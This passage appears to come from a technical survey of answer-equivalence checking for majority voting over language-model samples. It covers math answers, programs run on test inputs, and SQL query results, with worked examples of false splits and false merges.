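Choosing another tolerance doesn't solve the problem. Accepting 0.333 for 1/3 requires a relative tolerance of at least 0.001, which also groups 1,000 with 1,001. A better rule compares whole numbers exactly and allows a tolerance only when at least one answer is a decimal.

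Even for decimals, the right tolerance depends on the question. In a physics problem from *When to Vote, When to Rewrite*, the model gives 6.61 volts and the reference answer is 6.62, which the paper classifies as a calculation error. The difference is about 0.15%, so a 1% tolerance would accept the answer and a 0.01% tolerance would not. The problem asks for two decimal places, which favours the stricter tolerance. Tolerances also allow answer A to match B and B to match C when A does not match C, so the order of the samples can affect the clusters.

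### Comparing expressions, sets and intervals

For expressions with variables, a symbolic checker can subtract one expression from the other and try to simplify the difference to zero, which shows, for example, that (a + 5)(b + 2) equals ab + 2a + 5b + 10. Math-Verify tries string comparison and simple structural equality first, and sets a time limit on long calculations. A checker may therefore reach no verdict. In Xin's tests, a checker that used strings, then numbers, then SymPy returned no verdict on 12.7% of the equivalent pairs but was right on all the others. If a vote treats "no verdict" as "different", each such failure falsely splits two equivalent answers.

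Comparing sets and intervals takes more than algebra, because the right comparison can be determined only from the question. The solutions of x² − 5x + 6 = 0 are the same whether a response lists them as "2, 3" or "3, 2", but the points (2, 3) and (3, 2) are different. A checker that compares element by element treats the two solution lists as different answers, while one that ignores order treats the two points as the same. The notation (2, 3) can also mean the open interval from 2 to 3.

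Math-Verify's rule for comparing intervals with inequalities is sensible for grading but can go wrong in a vote, because the result depends on which answer is the reference. If the reference is the inequality 1 < x < 2, the library accepts the interval (1, 2), but if the reference is the interval, it rejects the inequality. Hugging Face chose this rule so that a model could not get credit for copying an inequality from the question instead of solving it.

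Suppose a vote uses the first member of each cluster as the reference. Three samples give 1 < x < 2, three give (1, 2), and four give (1, 3). If an inequality comes before the first (1, 2), the equivalent answers form a cluster of six and win. If (1, 2) comes first, the equivalent answers split into two clusters of three, and (1, 3) wins with four. The library has an option that accepts these matches in both directions, which should be turned on for voting.

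In most problems, a symbolic check is correct to group an unsimplified answer such as 12/36 with 1/3. But if the task is to factor x² − 5x + 6, a purely symbolic check puts the correct answer, (x − 2)(x − 3), in the same cluster as a response that just repeats x² − 5x + 6, because the two expressions are equal for every x.

### Falling back on a model judge

Some equivalences depend on context that is hard to write into rules. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, give the example of 0.5π and 90° in geometry. They tested three rule-based checkers on a reasoning model's answers, using as the standard GPT-4o's verdicts, which closely matched human judgments on 1,000 examples. More than 99% of the answers the checkers accepted were correct, but they accepted only 86% of the correct answers on average, and 78% on the hardest of four datasets.

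Huang and colleagues then added a language model as a judge to check only the answers that the rules reject. This raised the share of correct answers accepted by about three percentage points, and more than 98% of all acceptances were still right. The judge's own error rate is much higher, because the rules have already dealt with the easy cases. On the remaining answers, one 7-billion-parameter judge that was not trained for this task accepted 59% of the correct answers, and 79% of its acceptances were right. The best judge trained for the task accepted 86% of the correct answers, and 90% of its acceptances were right.

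In *Checking the Checkers* (2026), Gupta and Joshi survey such errors and find that model judges tend to accept wrong answers, while rule-based checkers tend to reject correct ones. They cite a test on MATH-500 in which a model judge accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones, while a rule-based checker accepted no wrong answers and rejected 10.4% of correct ones. Some model judges have approved a response consisting of a single colon.

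A judge has more chances to match different answers by mistake in a vote than in grading. Grading ten samples takes ten comparisons, but a vote can involve comparing all 45 pairs of samples. In the ten-sample example, 29 of those pairs are not equivalent. If a judge wrongly matched 2% of such pairs, independently, the chance of at least one false match would be 1 − 0.98²⁹, or about 44%. Comparing each new sample with only one member of each cluster reduces the number of comparisons, but a single mistake can then put a sample in the wrong cluster.

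Ontalvilla, Azkune and Ormazabal (2026), in *Agreement in Representation Space for Open-Ended Self-Consistency*, cluster the embeddings of whole responses, so they don't need to extract answers. On MATH-500, choosing from the largest cluster was up to 17 points more accurate than choosing a response at random, but random choice is a weak baseline for a voting method. Hoche and colleagues found false merges with a general-purpose encoder, which suggests that embeddings are risky for answers that may differ in one digit.

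### When a factor of 100 is a real difference

*When to Vote, When to Rewrite* combines most of these steps in a hierarchical matcher. The matcher first tidies the strings, then compares numbers within a tolerance and tuples, lists and matrices element by element. It uses symbolic comparison where numeric comparison is not enough. Like ModelScope's module, it also ignores factors of 100 when comparing numbers, as described earlier.

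The rule fixes the false split between "10%" and "10" described above, but common mistakes also change an answer by a factor of exactly 100. Asked for 5% of 80, a model that doesn't divide by 100 gets 400 instead of 4. The rule treats the two as equal, so it merges the correct answer with a wrong one in percentage problems, the kind it is meant for. Confusing metres with centimetres, or dollars with cents, has the same effect.

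Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so the rule is almost never needed there, but it would still treat 7 and 700 as the same answer.

In grading, the rule gives undeserved credit to at most two wrong values, because the reference answer is fixed. In a vote, the merged cluster may contain both 4 and 400, so the method needs another way to choose which to return. The consequences are larger in *When to Vote, When to Rewrite*, because its method also uses the matcher to decide when to stop sampling. It draws two answers and stops if they match. If they are 4 and 400, it treats them as agreeing and stops, although at most one is right. If the matcher had treated them as different, the method would have drawn another pair, and if those also disagreed, it would have rewritten the question and tried again. A safer rule would allow the conversion only when the question asks for a percentage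 or one of the answers has a percent sign.

The tidying step can also cause errors, because it removes brackets and converts capitals to lower case. If it removes the brackets from intervals, [−2, 1) and (−2, 1) become identical, although only the first contains −2. Lower-casing can change a formula's value. The area of a ring with outer radius R and inner radius r is π(R² − r²), which becomes zero if R is changed to r before the symbolic comparison.

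The paper also appears to contain a false split, though in the final grading rather than in the matching of samples. It lists [−2, 1) as an answer-format error because the reference is {x | −2 ≤ x < 1}, which is the same set.

### How often checkers disagree

Xin measured how much the choice of checker matters by rewriting 4,990 reference answers without changing their meaning, for example by using a different fraction notation or adding a full stop, and comparing them with the originals. Any rejection was therefore an error. The table shows how often each checker accepted the rewritten answers, counting only the kinds of notation it is meant to handle.

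| Checker | Equivalent answers accepted |
|---|---|
| String normaliser from DeepSeek-Math | 95.2% |
| Strings, then numbers, then SymPy | 87.3% |
| Math-Verify with LaTeX extraction | 79.9% |
| Math-Verify with plain expressions only | 53.8% |

The two configurations of Math-Verify disagreed on 49.9% of 31,266 pairs, mostly for trivial reasons. Whitespace and punctuation accounted for 93.0% of the LaTeX configuration's failures, and both configurations rejected `\frac{1}{2}` when a full stop followed it. A simple string normaliser did better than either configuration, so symbolic comparison is of little use if the earlier steps fail.

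These figures are not error rates for ordinary use. Xin notes that models do not produce the rewritten forms at equal rates, and 2,000 of the reference answers were artificial. Without the artificial answers, acceptance ranged from 57.5% to 88.3%. The plain-expression configuration is also narrower than the one Hugging Face recommends for model outputs, which uses both extractors.

Still, the configuration is easy to overlook. PyTorch's documentation describes a parser for MATH answers that compares them symbolically if Math-Verify is installed and otherwise compares strings after stripping whitespace. A vote that compared samples this way could return one half for the ten responses above on one computer and 2 on another.

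Checkers can disagree even more outside mathematics. In *General-Reasoner* (2025), a checker based on Math-Verify accepted 22.2% of 50,000 answers that Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash had judged correct, while a trained model judge accepted 78.7%. The sample included physics, engineering and other subjects, and the Math-Verify checker failed most often on lists and free text.

How much such errors affect a vote depends on whether the samples share a format. If all ten responses write `\frac{1}{2}` with a full stop, string matching puts them in one cluster, even though a grader might reject every one. If half omit the full stop, string matching splits them into two clusters of five. A checker's rejection rate against reference answers therefore doesn't directly measure how much agreement is lost.

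The failures also tend to concentrate on particular questions. Gupta and Joshi cite a correlation of 0.53 between checker errors on eight responses to the same question, although shared difficulty may explain part of it. A check can therefore have a low average error rate and still fail on most of the samples for a few questions. *Teaming LLMs to Detect and Mitigate Hallucinations* uses one check both to cluster mathematical answers and to grade them, so a notation that the check cannot handle can both lower agreement and cause a correct answer to be marked wrong.

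### Countdown: when the value is already known

Comparison by value assumes that the value is the answer, which isn't true in the Countdown game. A player receives several numbers and a target value, and must answer with an arithmetic expression that combines the numbers to reach the target. With the numbers 3, 5 and 10 and a target of 35, both 3 × 10 + 5 and (10 − 3) × 5 are solutions.

Suppose a model's ten samples are:

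| Expression | Samples | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10 + 5 | 2 | 35 |
| 5 + 10 × 3 | 1 | 35 |
| (10 − 3) × 5 | 2 | 35 |
| 3 × 5 + 10 | 4 | 25 |
| 10 × 5 − 3 | 1 | 47 |

String matching returns 3 × 5 + 10, which is wrong, with agreement 0.4. Replacing the numbers with letters and comparing the expressions symbolically can repair the false splits. With a = 3, b = 5 and c = 10, the first two rows become ac + b and b + ca, which are algebraically identical. The third becomes (c − a)b, which is a different solution. The correct samples now form clusters of three and two, so the wrong expression still wins with four.

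Comparing by value puts all five correct samples in one cluster, which wins with agreement 0.5. This looks like the repair that rescued one half, but here the cluster for 35 contains every sample that reaches the target and no others. The check has sorted the samples by whether they are correct. (It also needs to confirm that each expression uses only the given numbers, since 7 × 5 is 35 too.)

Once the check has computed the values, voting is unnecessary. If only one sample in ten reached 35, comparing each value with the target would find that sample, whereas a vote might discard it. The agreement of 0.5 is also no longer a useful measure of confidence. It estimates how often the model solves the puzzle, but the returned expression is certain to be correct because the check has already evaluated it.

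## Comparing programs by running them

A program gives an output for every input, so two programs can't be compared by a single value the way two Countdown expressions can. Usually nobody has a list of the correct outputs.

### Why not compare the code?

Two samples rarely contain exactly the same code, so Jiang, Yi and Zhu (2026), in *Semantic Voting*, tried removing superficial differences before voting. They parsed each program into a syntax tree, standardized the variable names, deleted the documentation and voted on the resulting structures. This matches programs that differ only in naming or layout, but not a loop and a recursive function that do the same job. On HumanEval+, a benchmark of 164 short Python tasks, the vote picked a correct program for 90.9% to 95.7% of tasks, depending on the model. Taking the first sample that parsed, without voting, did at least as well for all three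 models.

Looser comparisons of text can still help. Shi, Fried and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Language to Code Translation with Execution*, had some success choosing the program whose text overlaps most with the others, and suggest this method when the code can't be run. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (2026) groups contest programs by shared sequences of tokens, but takes one candidate from each group instead of holding a vote, so recognising near-copies is enough.

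No procedure can decide, for every pair of programs, whether the two are equivalent. Suppose one could. Take any program P and any input x, and write a new program that ignores its own input, runs P on x and then returns 0. If P stops on x, the new program is equivalent to one that just returns 0, and if P never stops, it isn't. The procedure could therefore tell whether any program stops on any input, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do that.

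*A Theoretical Analysis of Test-Driven Code Generation* (Menet, Hersche and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by assuming strict limits on running time and program length. These limits make it possible in principle to decide whether two programs are equivalent, but trying every input is still impractical. A function of two 64-bit integers has 2¹²⁸ possible inputs (about 3.4 × 10³⁸), so a check can try only a tiny fraction of them.

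### Output signatures

The basic algorithm is short:

1. Choose a fixed list of inputs.
2. Run every program on every input in a sandbox, an isolated environment where faulty code can do no damage, with a time limit.
3. Record each program's outputs in order. This list is its *output signature*.
4. Put programs with identical signatures in one cluster, and return a program from the largest.

Programs can be compared without knowing the correct outputs, so a language model can supply the inputs for a new task. Jiang and colleagues first ask a model for ten kinds of input, such as an empty list or a sorted list with duplicates, and then for several examples of each kind, for a total of 50 inputs. Running 50 programs on every input means 2,500 runs per task. These take 10 to 30 seconds on a local machine, compared with 90 to 700 seconds for the model to write the programs.

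Comparing program outputs raises the same problems as comparing mathematical answers, and it raises them for every input. Jiang and colleagues round decimals to six places and then compare the text Python displays for each value. Under that rule, the integer 1 and the decimal 1.0 are different outputs, and so are a list and a tuple with the same contents. If the type doesn't matter for the task, these are false splits.

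Now suppose the task is to count the vowels in a word, treating capitals like small letters and not counting y. Ten samples contain four kinds of program:

| Program | Samples | Output for "cat" | Output for "Extremely" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Misses capital letters | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Counts y as a vowel | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Counts each different vowel once | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The output signatures form four clusters, and the correct program wins with agreement 0.4.

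### Pass/fail signatures

A *pass/fail signature*, like the one in UCoder, requires an expected output for each input. Here the expected outputs are 1 and 3. The four correct programs pass both tests. The other six pass the first and fail the second, so they form one cluster, which wins with agreement 0.6 even though its programs give three different outputs on "Extremely".

The expected outputs can also be wrong, since a model usually has to write them too. If the model mistakenly counts y, it will expect 4 for "Extremely". The two programs that count y then pass both tests, and the correct programs end up in a cluster of eight that also contains two kinds of incorrect program. The output signatures would stay the same, because they don't depend on expected outputs.

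Pass/fail signatures have an advantage when a task has several correct outputs. If the task is to find any shortest route through a maze, two correct programs may return different routes. Output signatures would separate these programs, but pass/fail signatures put them in the same cluster if the tests accept any shortest route.

### AlphaCode, MBR-Exec and CodeT

The early methods differ in what they compare and how they use the clusters. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022) describes DeepMind's system for programming contests, which generated up to a million programs per problem but could submit only ten. It first discarded the roughly 99% of programs that failed the example tests in the problem statement. A separately trained model then wrote new inputs, and the system grouped the remaining programs by their outputs on those inputs. It submitted one program from each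 cluster, starting with the largest. With 100,000 samples per problem, clustering raised the share of test problems solved from 27.7% to 29.6%.

Some of AlphaCode's generated inputs were probably invalid, but the paper argues that even invalid inputs can help to group programs. This argument is more reasonable when a system can submit ten programs than when it can submit only one. If an invalid input splits the correct programs into two clusters, AlphaCode may still submit a program from each. In a vote that returns a single program, the same split can let a cluster of incorrect programs win.

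MBR-Exec, the method that Shi and colleagues introduced, does return a single program. The name refers to minimum Bayes risk, a rule that picks the candidate with the lowest expected loss. Here the loss between two programs is

$$\ell(p_i, p_j) = \max_{t \in T} \mathbf{1}[p_i(t) \neq p_j(t)],$$

where $T$ is the set of test inputs. It is 0 if the two programs give the same output on every input and 1 otherwise. If all the runs succeed, a program in a cluster of $n$ out of $N$ samples has a total loss of $N-n$, so the lowest loss belongs to the largest cluster. The method is therefore a plurality vote on output signatures, with ties going to the program that the model considered most likely.

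CodeT groups programs by their pass/fail signatures. As Menet and colleagues describe it, a model writes tests with expected outputs, programs that pass the same tests form a cluster, and each cluster's score is its size multiplied by the number of tests passed. In the vowel example, the correct cluster scores 4 × 2 = 8 and the cluster of six scores 6 × 1 = 6, so the correct cluster wins despite being smaller. But if the model's test for "Extremely" has the wrong expected output, 4, the cluster of eight, in which only half of the programs are correct, scores 8 × 1 = 8 and beats the programs that count y, which score 2 × 2 = 4.

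Menet and colleagues classify and test MBR-Exec as a pass/fail method, although the original method compares outputs. Their MBR-Exec results therefore provide little evidence about voting on output signatures.

Later methods often combine execution with other evidence. *Execution-Anchored Hallucination Calibration Reranking for Verilog Code Generation* (2026) groups candidate hardware designs by exact execution results, then ranks the groups by a weighted sum of an execution score (60%) and the best reasoning score of any member (40%).

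### Partial credit for shared outputs

Under exact matching, two programs that give different outputs on one of 50 inputs count as different, the same as two programs that never agree. *Soft* scoring instead gives credit for each input on which their outputs match.

FunCoder, from Chen, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Divide-and-Conquer Meets Consensus*, breaks a task into small functions and samples several versions of each. It defines the similarity of two versions as the share of inputs on which their outputs match, and keeps the version with the highest total similarity to the others. Launer, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Majority Voting for Code Generation*, apply the same idea to whole programs and call it Functional Majority Voting (FMV). The score of program $c_i$ is

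$$S(c_i) = \sum_{j \neq i} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathbf{1}(o_{i,k} = o_{j,k}),$$

where $o_{i,k}$ is its output on input $k$ and $K$ is the number of inputs. FMV returns the program with the highest score.

To see how this can help, take a different set of ten samples for the vowel task. The inputs are now three words and the empty string:

| Program | Samples | "cat" | "Apple" | "Oboe" | Empty string | FMV score |
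|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, returns 0 for the empty string | 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 25 |
| Correct, returns nothing for the empty string | 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 | none | 21 |
| Misses capital letters | 4 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 21 |

Exact matching returns a program that misses capital letters, which received four votes. The two kinds of correct program are counted separately only because they differ on the empty string, which isn't a valid input because the task is about words. FMV gives these programs credit for the three outputs they share and returns a correct one.

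But partial credit also goes to wrong programs that share a bug. In a second example, "sky" replaces the empty string, and its correct output is 0. Four samples are correct, three miss capital letters, and three miss capital letters and also count y. For the four words, the correct programs now output 1, 2, 3, 0; the first wrong kind outputs 1, 1, 2, 0; and the second outputs 1, 1, 2, 1. Exact matching returns a correct program, with four votes. FMV gives the correct programs 21 points each and the first wrong kind 25, so it returns a wrong one. This time the two kinds of wrong program behave differently on a valid input, but under partial credit they still add to each other's scores on the other three words.

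Soft scores are also hard to interpret as confidence. A winning score of 25 out of 36 means that the program shares 69% of its outputs with the other samples on average, but only three of the ten samples have its exact signature.

There are other ways to give partial credit. *Entropy-Regularized Rank-Masked Policy Optimization for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning in Code Generation* (2026) scores each program by how often its output matches the most common output for the same input, and uses this score, called Probe Consensus Reward, for training. According to the paper, a correct program with a rare but valid behaviour can score badly. *ExeCRE* instead estimates each program's reliability from its pattern of agreement with the others. This resembles the Dawid–Skene method for combining labels from human annotators of unknown accuracy.

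The best evidence for soft scoring comes from FunCoder. In an experiment with GPT-3.5 on HumanEval, the original version of the 164-task benchmark, Chen and colleagues kept the rest of the system fixed and changed how it chose among 11 versions of each function:

| How FunCoder chose | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Total similarity of outputs | 85.4% |
| Tests written by the model | 80.5% |
| No selection | 78.7% |
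| Exact clusters, as in AlphaCode | 75.0% |

Exact clustering did worse than no selection. False splits could explain this, but the experiment doesn't isolate the cause, and exact matching has done better elsewhere. *Chopthin-Consensus Power Sampling* (2026) compared voting on exact signatures with a weighted random draw from the same kind of sampler. Of the 164 HumanEval tasks, voting solved four more with one Qwen model, five more with another, and one fewer with a third. Shi and colleagues found no significant difference between exact and soft scoring on basic Python problems, though they had at most three inputs per problem.

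### Functional Majority Voting on LiveCodeBench

Launer and colleagues tested FMV on LiveCodeBench-v6, a benchmark of programming problems, with 64 samples per problem. A single sample from the small model Qwen3-4B-Instruct was correct 30.8% of the time on average, while the program FMV chose was correct 41.2% of the time. At least one of the 64 samples was correct on 48.9% of the problems, so FMV achieved a little over half of the gain possible from choosing among the samples.

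They also compared FMV with GenCluster, which groups programs by their outputs too, but then has a language model judge pairs of candidates in a tournament. With the "thinking" version of the same Qwen model, GenCluster raised accuracy from 37.7% for a single sample to 52.7%. A vote based on embeddings reached 48.1%. Launer and colleagues call this baseline Semantic Voting, but it is unrelated to the method of Jiang and colleagues. They report that FMV matched or beat GenCluster across the models they tried. FMV also needs no further calls to a language model after the programs are generated.

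These results come from unusually good inputs. FMV ran the programs on the benchmark's own test inputs, without the expected outputs, and the benchmark then graded them on the same inputs. Any two programs with the same signature would therefore receive the same grade, so the vote could not group a passing program with a failing one. Launer and colleagues chose this set-up to separate the effect of the voting rule from that of test quality. The gain could be smaller with inputs written by a model.

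### What the theory proves about soft scoring

Menet and colleagues put exact and soft scoring in one formula. Their *functional similarity* is $\mu^s$, where $\mu$ is the expected share of tests on which two programs give the same output and $s$ controls how strict the comparison is. With $s = 1$, it is the share of matching outputs, as in FMV. As $s$ grows, $\mu^s$ tends to 0 unless $\mu = 1$. In the limit, the measure becomes *functional equivalence*, which requires a match on every test that might be drawn.

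Nobody can run every possible test, so both quantities have to be estimated from a sample. Menet and colleagues prove that the soft estimate is unbiased and that, with $m$ test suites, its *signal-to-noise ratio* is at least $m^2$ times that of the exact estimate. They define this ratio as the square of an estimate's mean divided by its variance.

Suppose, for example, that each suite has one test and two programs match on 90% of tests. With ten tests, the soft estimate is the share that match. Its mean is 0.9 and its variance is 0.9 × 0.1 / 10 = 0.009, so its ratio of squared mean to variance is 90. The exact estimate is 1 if all ten match, which happens with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, and 0 otherwise. Its ratio is about 0.54. The soft estimate's ratio is about 168 times higher, above the guaranteed factor of 100.

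However, a higher signal-to-noise ratio doesn't mean that soft scoring is better at telling whether two programs are the same. The theorem requires $\mu$ to be strictly between 0 and 1, so it covers only pairs that sometimes differ. A faithful check would separate every such pair that differs on a valid input. In the example, the exact estimate wrongly reports a match 35% of the time with ten tests, but only 0.5% of the time with 50. Adding tests makes the estimate more accurate, but its signal-to-noise ratio falls towards zero because its mean also falls towards zero.

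The theorem does show that soft scores vary less from one set of tests to another. A second theorem shows that if two programs have a similarity of at least $1-\varepsilon$, their overall scores differ by at most $\sqrt{2\varepsilon}$. This is helpful when the rare difference between the programs comes from an invalid input, but not when it comes from a bug.

The experiments used only pass/fail results, with ten programs and ten test suites per task. Soft scoring generally did better, but not always. On a set of quantum-programming tasks with OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, it raised CodeT's accuracy from 51.3% to 54.1% but lowered MBR-Exec's from 47.7% to 47.1%.

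MaxPass, which ignores agreement and picks the program that passes the most tests, consistently beat MBR-Exec. This may be partly because pass/fail signatures don't distinguish between different failures. When Menet and colleagues checked how well MaxPass scores ranked programs by correctness, the exact version did slightly better than the soft one, even though its signal-to-noise ratio was far lower.

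### When the voting rule hardly matters

Jiang and colleagues compared three rules on the same signatures: exact clusters, voting weighted by how often a program runs without error, and a version of MBR-Exec that counts matches input by input. They tested three Gemini models at three levels of reasoning effort on HumanEval+ and on MBPP+, a benchmark of 378 basic Python tasks. The difference between exact clusters and each of the other two rules was not statistically significant in any of the 18 combinations of model, effort level and benchmark. Exact clusters and weighted voting differed by at most 0.8 percentage points.

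Almost any sensible rule would return the same program here, because the largest cluster held 38 to 48 of the 50 programs on average. Exact clustering passed over an available correct program on only about 3% of tasks, so another rule could improve on it very little. FunCoder reported much larger differences, but with a weaker model, so the two findings don't conflict.

The choice of inputs mattered more. Using the same programs, Jiang and colleagues gained up to 11.3 points by replacing the few examples in the task description with inputs from their two-step procedure.

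Voting added little on these tasks. On MBPP+ with the mid-sized Gemini model, a single response generated by always taking the most likely next token was correct 95.2% of the time. The three voting rules scored between 91.0% and 92.3% at the medium and high reasoning levels. These rules selected from samples the model had drawn more randomly, and on some tasks those samples were worse.

### Crashes and timeouts

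Jiang and colleagues also tested a rule that discards any program that crashes on any input, then votes on the outputs of the rest. It scored 43.9% to 77.4% on HumanEval+, well below the scores from taking the first sample that parsed. A model that writes 50 inputs will sometimes write an invalid one, and a correct program may crash on it. On some tasks every program crashed at least once, which left the rule with no program to return.

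FMV discards programs in the same way and still worked well for Launer and colleagues, probably because the programs ran on the benchmark's own inputs. A program that crashes on those inputs would fail the grading anyway, so discarding it does no harm.

Suppose that the task is to return the average of a non-empty list. Six of ten samples are correct, and crash on the empty list because they divide by zero. The other four return the median instead, with a special case that returns 0 for the empty list. The inputs are [1, 2, 6], [0, 1, 5] and the empty list. The correct programs give 3, 2 and a crash, while the others give 2, 1 and 0. The rules treat the crash differently:

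| Treatment of a crash | Method | Program returned |
|---|---|---|
| The program matches no other program | MBR-Exec | Median |
| Discard the program | FMV | Median |
| Record the type of error as an output | *Chopthin-Consensus Power Sampling* | Average |
| Record the type of error, but prefer clusters with no errors | Jiang and colleagues | Median |
| Give no credit for that input only | Probe Consensus Reward | Average |

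One invalid input makes three of the five methods return the wrong program, even though most of the samples are correct. FMV would also report complete agreement, because only the four median programs remain. CodeT treats a crash as a failed test, so its result depends on whether the model wrote a test for the empty list.

Recording the type of error gives the right result here, but if many samples omit the same import, they may all fail with the same error on every input and form a large cluster, even if the rest of their code has nothing in common. Jiang and colleagues' preference for clusters with no errors protects against this, but in the averaging example it makes four median programs beat six correct ones. It is also unsuitable for tasks that require an error on certain inputs, since every correct program would then have an error in its signature. It would be safer to remove invalid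 inputs before the vote, if the task description makes clear which inputs are valid.

A timeout is harder to interpret than a crash, because no time limit can separate a program that will never stop from one that is slow. Shi and colleagues allow ten seconds and count a timeout as a failure. Jiang and colleagues allow five and record the timeout in the signature, so two programs that time out on the same input still match on that input. In a programming contest, a program that is too slow is wrong. Elsewhere, a time limit can put a slow correct program and a fast one in different clusters, and a program close to the limit may change clusters when the computer is busy.

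### Comparing database queries

SQL, the standard language for querying databases, is a convenient case because the database itself serves as the input. In *Query and Conquer*, Borchmann and Wydmuch (2025) point out that two different queries can return the same table, for example when one lists each department once with the keyword DISTINCT and the other does so by grouping rows. In Shi and colleagues' experiments on Spider, a benchmark of database questions, voting on the results of 25 queries from OpenAI's Codex model gave 63.6% accuracy, compared with 48.5% for a single query.

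Borchmann and Wydmuch use a soft comparison. For result tables $A$ and $B$, the similarity is

$$S(A,B) = \frac{\sum_{c}\sum_{v} \min\bigl(f_{A_c}(v),\, f_{B_c}(v)\bigr)}{\max(|A|,|B|)},$$

where $f_{A_c}(v)$ is the number of times value $v$ appears in column $c$ of table $A$, and $|A|$ is the number of cells in the table. If one query returns a single column with three names and another returns two of the same names, the similarity is 2/3. The method picks the query with the highest total similarity to the others. Queries that fail to run get low similarity, so they rarely win.

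The formula ignores row order, which is right for most questions but wrong when the user asks for a sorted list. It also counts each column separately, so it ignores which values share a row. Suppose one query returns Ann in Sales and Bob in Legal, while another returns Ann in Legal and Bob in Sales. Each column contains the same values in both tables, so the similarity is 1 even though the answers contradict each other. The opposite error can occur when two queries return the same values under different column names, which gives a similarity of 0.

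Even so, comparing query results works better than comparing query text. On BIRD, a harder benchmark of database questions, Qwen 2.5 Coder 7B scored 44.1% with a single query and 45.4% with a vote on the normalised text of ten queries. A vote on the results of ten queries scored 51.7%, and using 30 queries raised the score to 54.8%. Stronger models gained less. GPT-4o rose only from 51.6% to 52.9% with 30 queries.

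When a query takes too much time or computing power to run, the method can compare execution plans instead. A plan lists the steps the database would take, such as scanning or joining tables, and the database can produce one without running the query. With 30 samples from the same Qwen model, this version scored 53.1%. It could count two queries as different answers when they reach the same result by different steps, but the loss in accuracy here was small.

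Borchmann and Wydmuch also compare unfinished queries, using PipeSQL, a dialect in which every completed step is a valid query. The model writes several versions of the next step, and the method keeps the one whose result is most similar to the others. This can treat queries as disagreeing when they would have ended up equivalent. For example, a query that starts with the employees table and joins the departments table gives the same final result as one that starts with departments and joins employees, but after one step their results have nothing in common. With Llama 3.3 70B, comparing step by step lowered accuracy from 51.2% to 48.7%. Dropping a candidate only after it had lost three comparisons raised accuracy to 52.0%.

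## How weak tests produce spurious agreement

A program with a bug usually gives the right output on easy inputs. If the tests contain only easy inputs, faulty programs match the correct ones and one another, even when their bugs are unrelated. These false merges can make the largest cluster much bigger. The extra agreement is *spurious* because it comes from the choice of tests and would vanish under a faithful check.

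### The chance of a false merge

Suppose two programs give different outputs on a fraction $d$ of inputs. A single random input fails to separate them with probability $1-d$. If the tests are independent, the chance that all $m$ of them fail is

$$P(\text{false merge}) = (1-d)^m.$$

| Inputs on which the programs differ | False merge with 10 tests | False merge with 50 tests | Tests needed to get below 5% |
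|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.60 | 0.08 | 59 |
| 1% | 0.90 | 0.61 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 0.99 | 0.95 | 2,995 |

Fifty tests will usually separate programs that differ often, but they do almost nothing about rare bugs.

$d$ depends on how the inputs are generated as well as on the programs. Suppose two programs differ only on the empty list. If a generator picks list lengths evenly from 0 to 999, $d$ is 0.1%, and 50 tests miss the difference 95% of the time. If the generator always includes the empty list, that one test reveals the difference. If it never produces an empty list, $d$ is zero and the difference will not be found however many tests are run.

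For the same reason, using an average $d$ in the formula underestimates the false-merge rate. Suppose half of the pairs of programs differ on 10% of the generator's inputs, and the other half differ only on inputs it never produces. The average $d$ is 5%, so with 50 tests the formula gives a false-merge rate of 8%, but the actual rate is just over 50%.

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation*, found this kind of ceiling in practice. They collected 1,840 contest problems, with an average of about 37 incorrect human submissions each, and ran the submissions on growing numbers of random inputs. The share of faulty programs detected levelled off below 100%. They explain this by correlation between tests, and estimate that $n$ tests with average correlation $\rho$ are worth only about

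$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With a correlation of just 0.02, 50 tests are worth about 25, and no number of tests is worth more than 50. For two programs that differ on 5% of inputs, this raises the chance of a false merge with 50 tests from 8% to 27%.

### How different can matching programs be?

The calculation also works in reverse. Chan and Cotterell (2026), in *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors*, bound how often a program can be wrong if it matches the correct program on $N$ random inputs. Give each possible program $f$ a probability $p^0(f)$ before drawing the inputs. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every program that matches on all $N$ inputs has an error rate of at most

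$$\frac{\ln(1/p^0(f)) + \ln(1/\delta)}{N}.$$

The bound holds because a program with an error rate above $\varepsilon$ matches on all $N$ inputs with probability at most $(1-\varepsilon)^N \le e^{-\varepsilon N}$. When $\varepsilon$ equals the bound, $e^{-\varepsilon N}$ is $p^0(f)\,\delta$, which sums to at most $\delta$ over all programs.

For a program with a prior probability of 1 in 1,000 and $\delta = 0.05$, 50 matching inputs guarantee only that the error rate is at most 20%. Lowering that bound to 1% takes nearly 1,000 matching inputs.

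The same argument gives a guarantee for voting that needs no prior. Ten programs form 45 pairs. After 50 random tests, there is at least a 95% chance that every pair with identical signatures differs on at most $\ln(45/0.05)/50$, or about 14%, of inputs. Both guarantees apply only to inputs drawn the same way as the tests. If users supply empty lists more often than the generator does, matching programs may differ more often in use.

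### Ten median functions

Suppose the task is to return the median of a non-empty list of numbers, which for a list of even length is the average of the two middle values. Ten samples contain four kinds of program:

| Program | Samples | [1, 4, 9] | [9, 1, 4] | [1, 2, 3, 10] |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 3 | 4 | 4 | 2.5 |
| Returns the upper middle value instead of averaging | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
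| Does not sort the list | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2.5 |
| Always crashes | 1 | crash | crash | crash |

If every test is a sorted list of odd length, like [1, 4, 9], nine programs agree. A thousand more lists of this kind would not change that. Adding the other two lists, separately or together, gives these results:

| Tests | Cluster sizes | Agreement | Chance that a random member of the largest cluster is correct |
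|---|---|---|---|
| Sorted, odd length only | 9, 1 | 0.9 | 1 in 3 |
| Plus an unsorted list of odd length | 7, 2, 1 | 0.7 | 3 in 7 |
| Plus a sorted list of even length | 5, 4, 1 | 0.5 | 3 in 5 |
| Plus both | 4, 3, 2, 1 | 0.4 | 0 |

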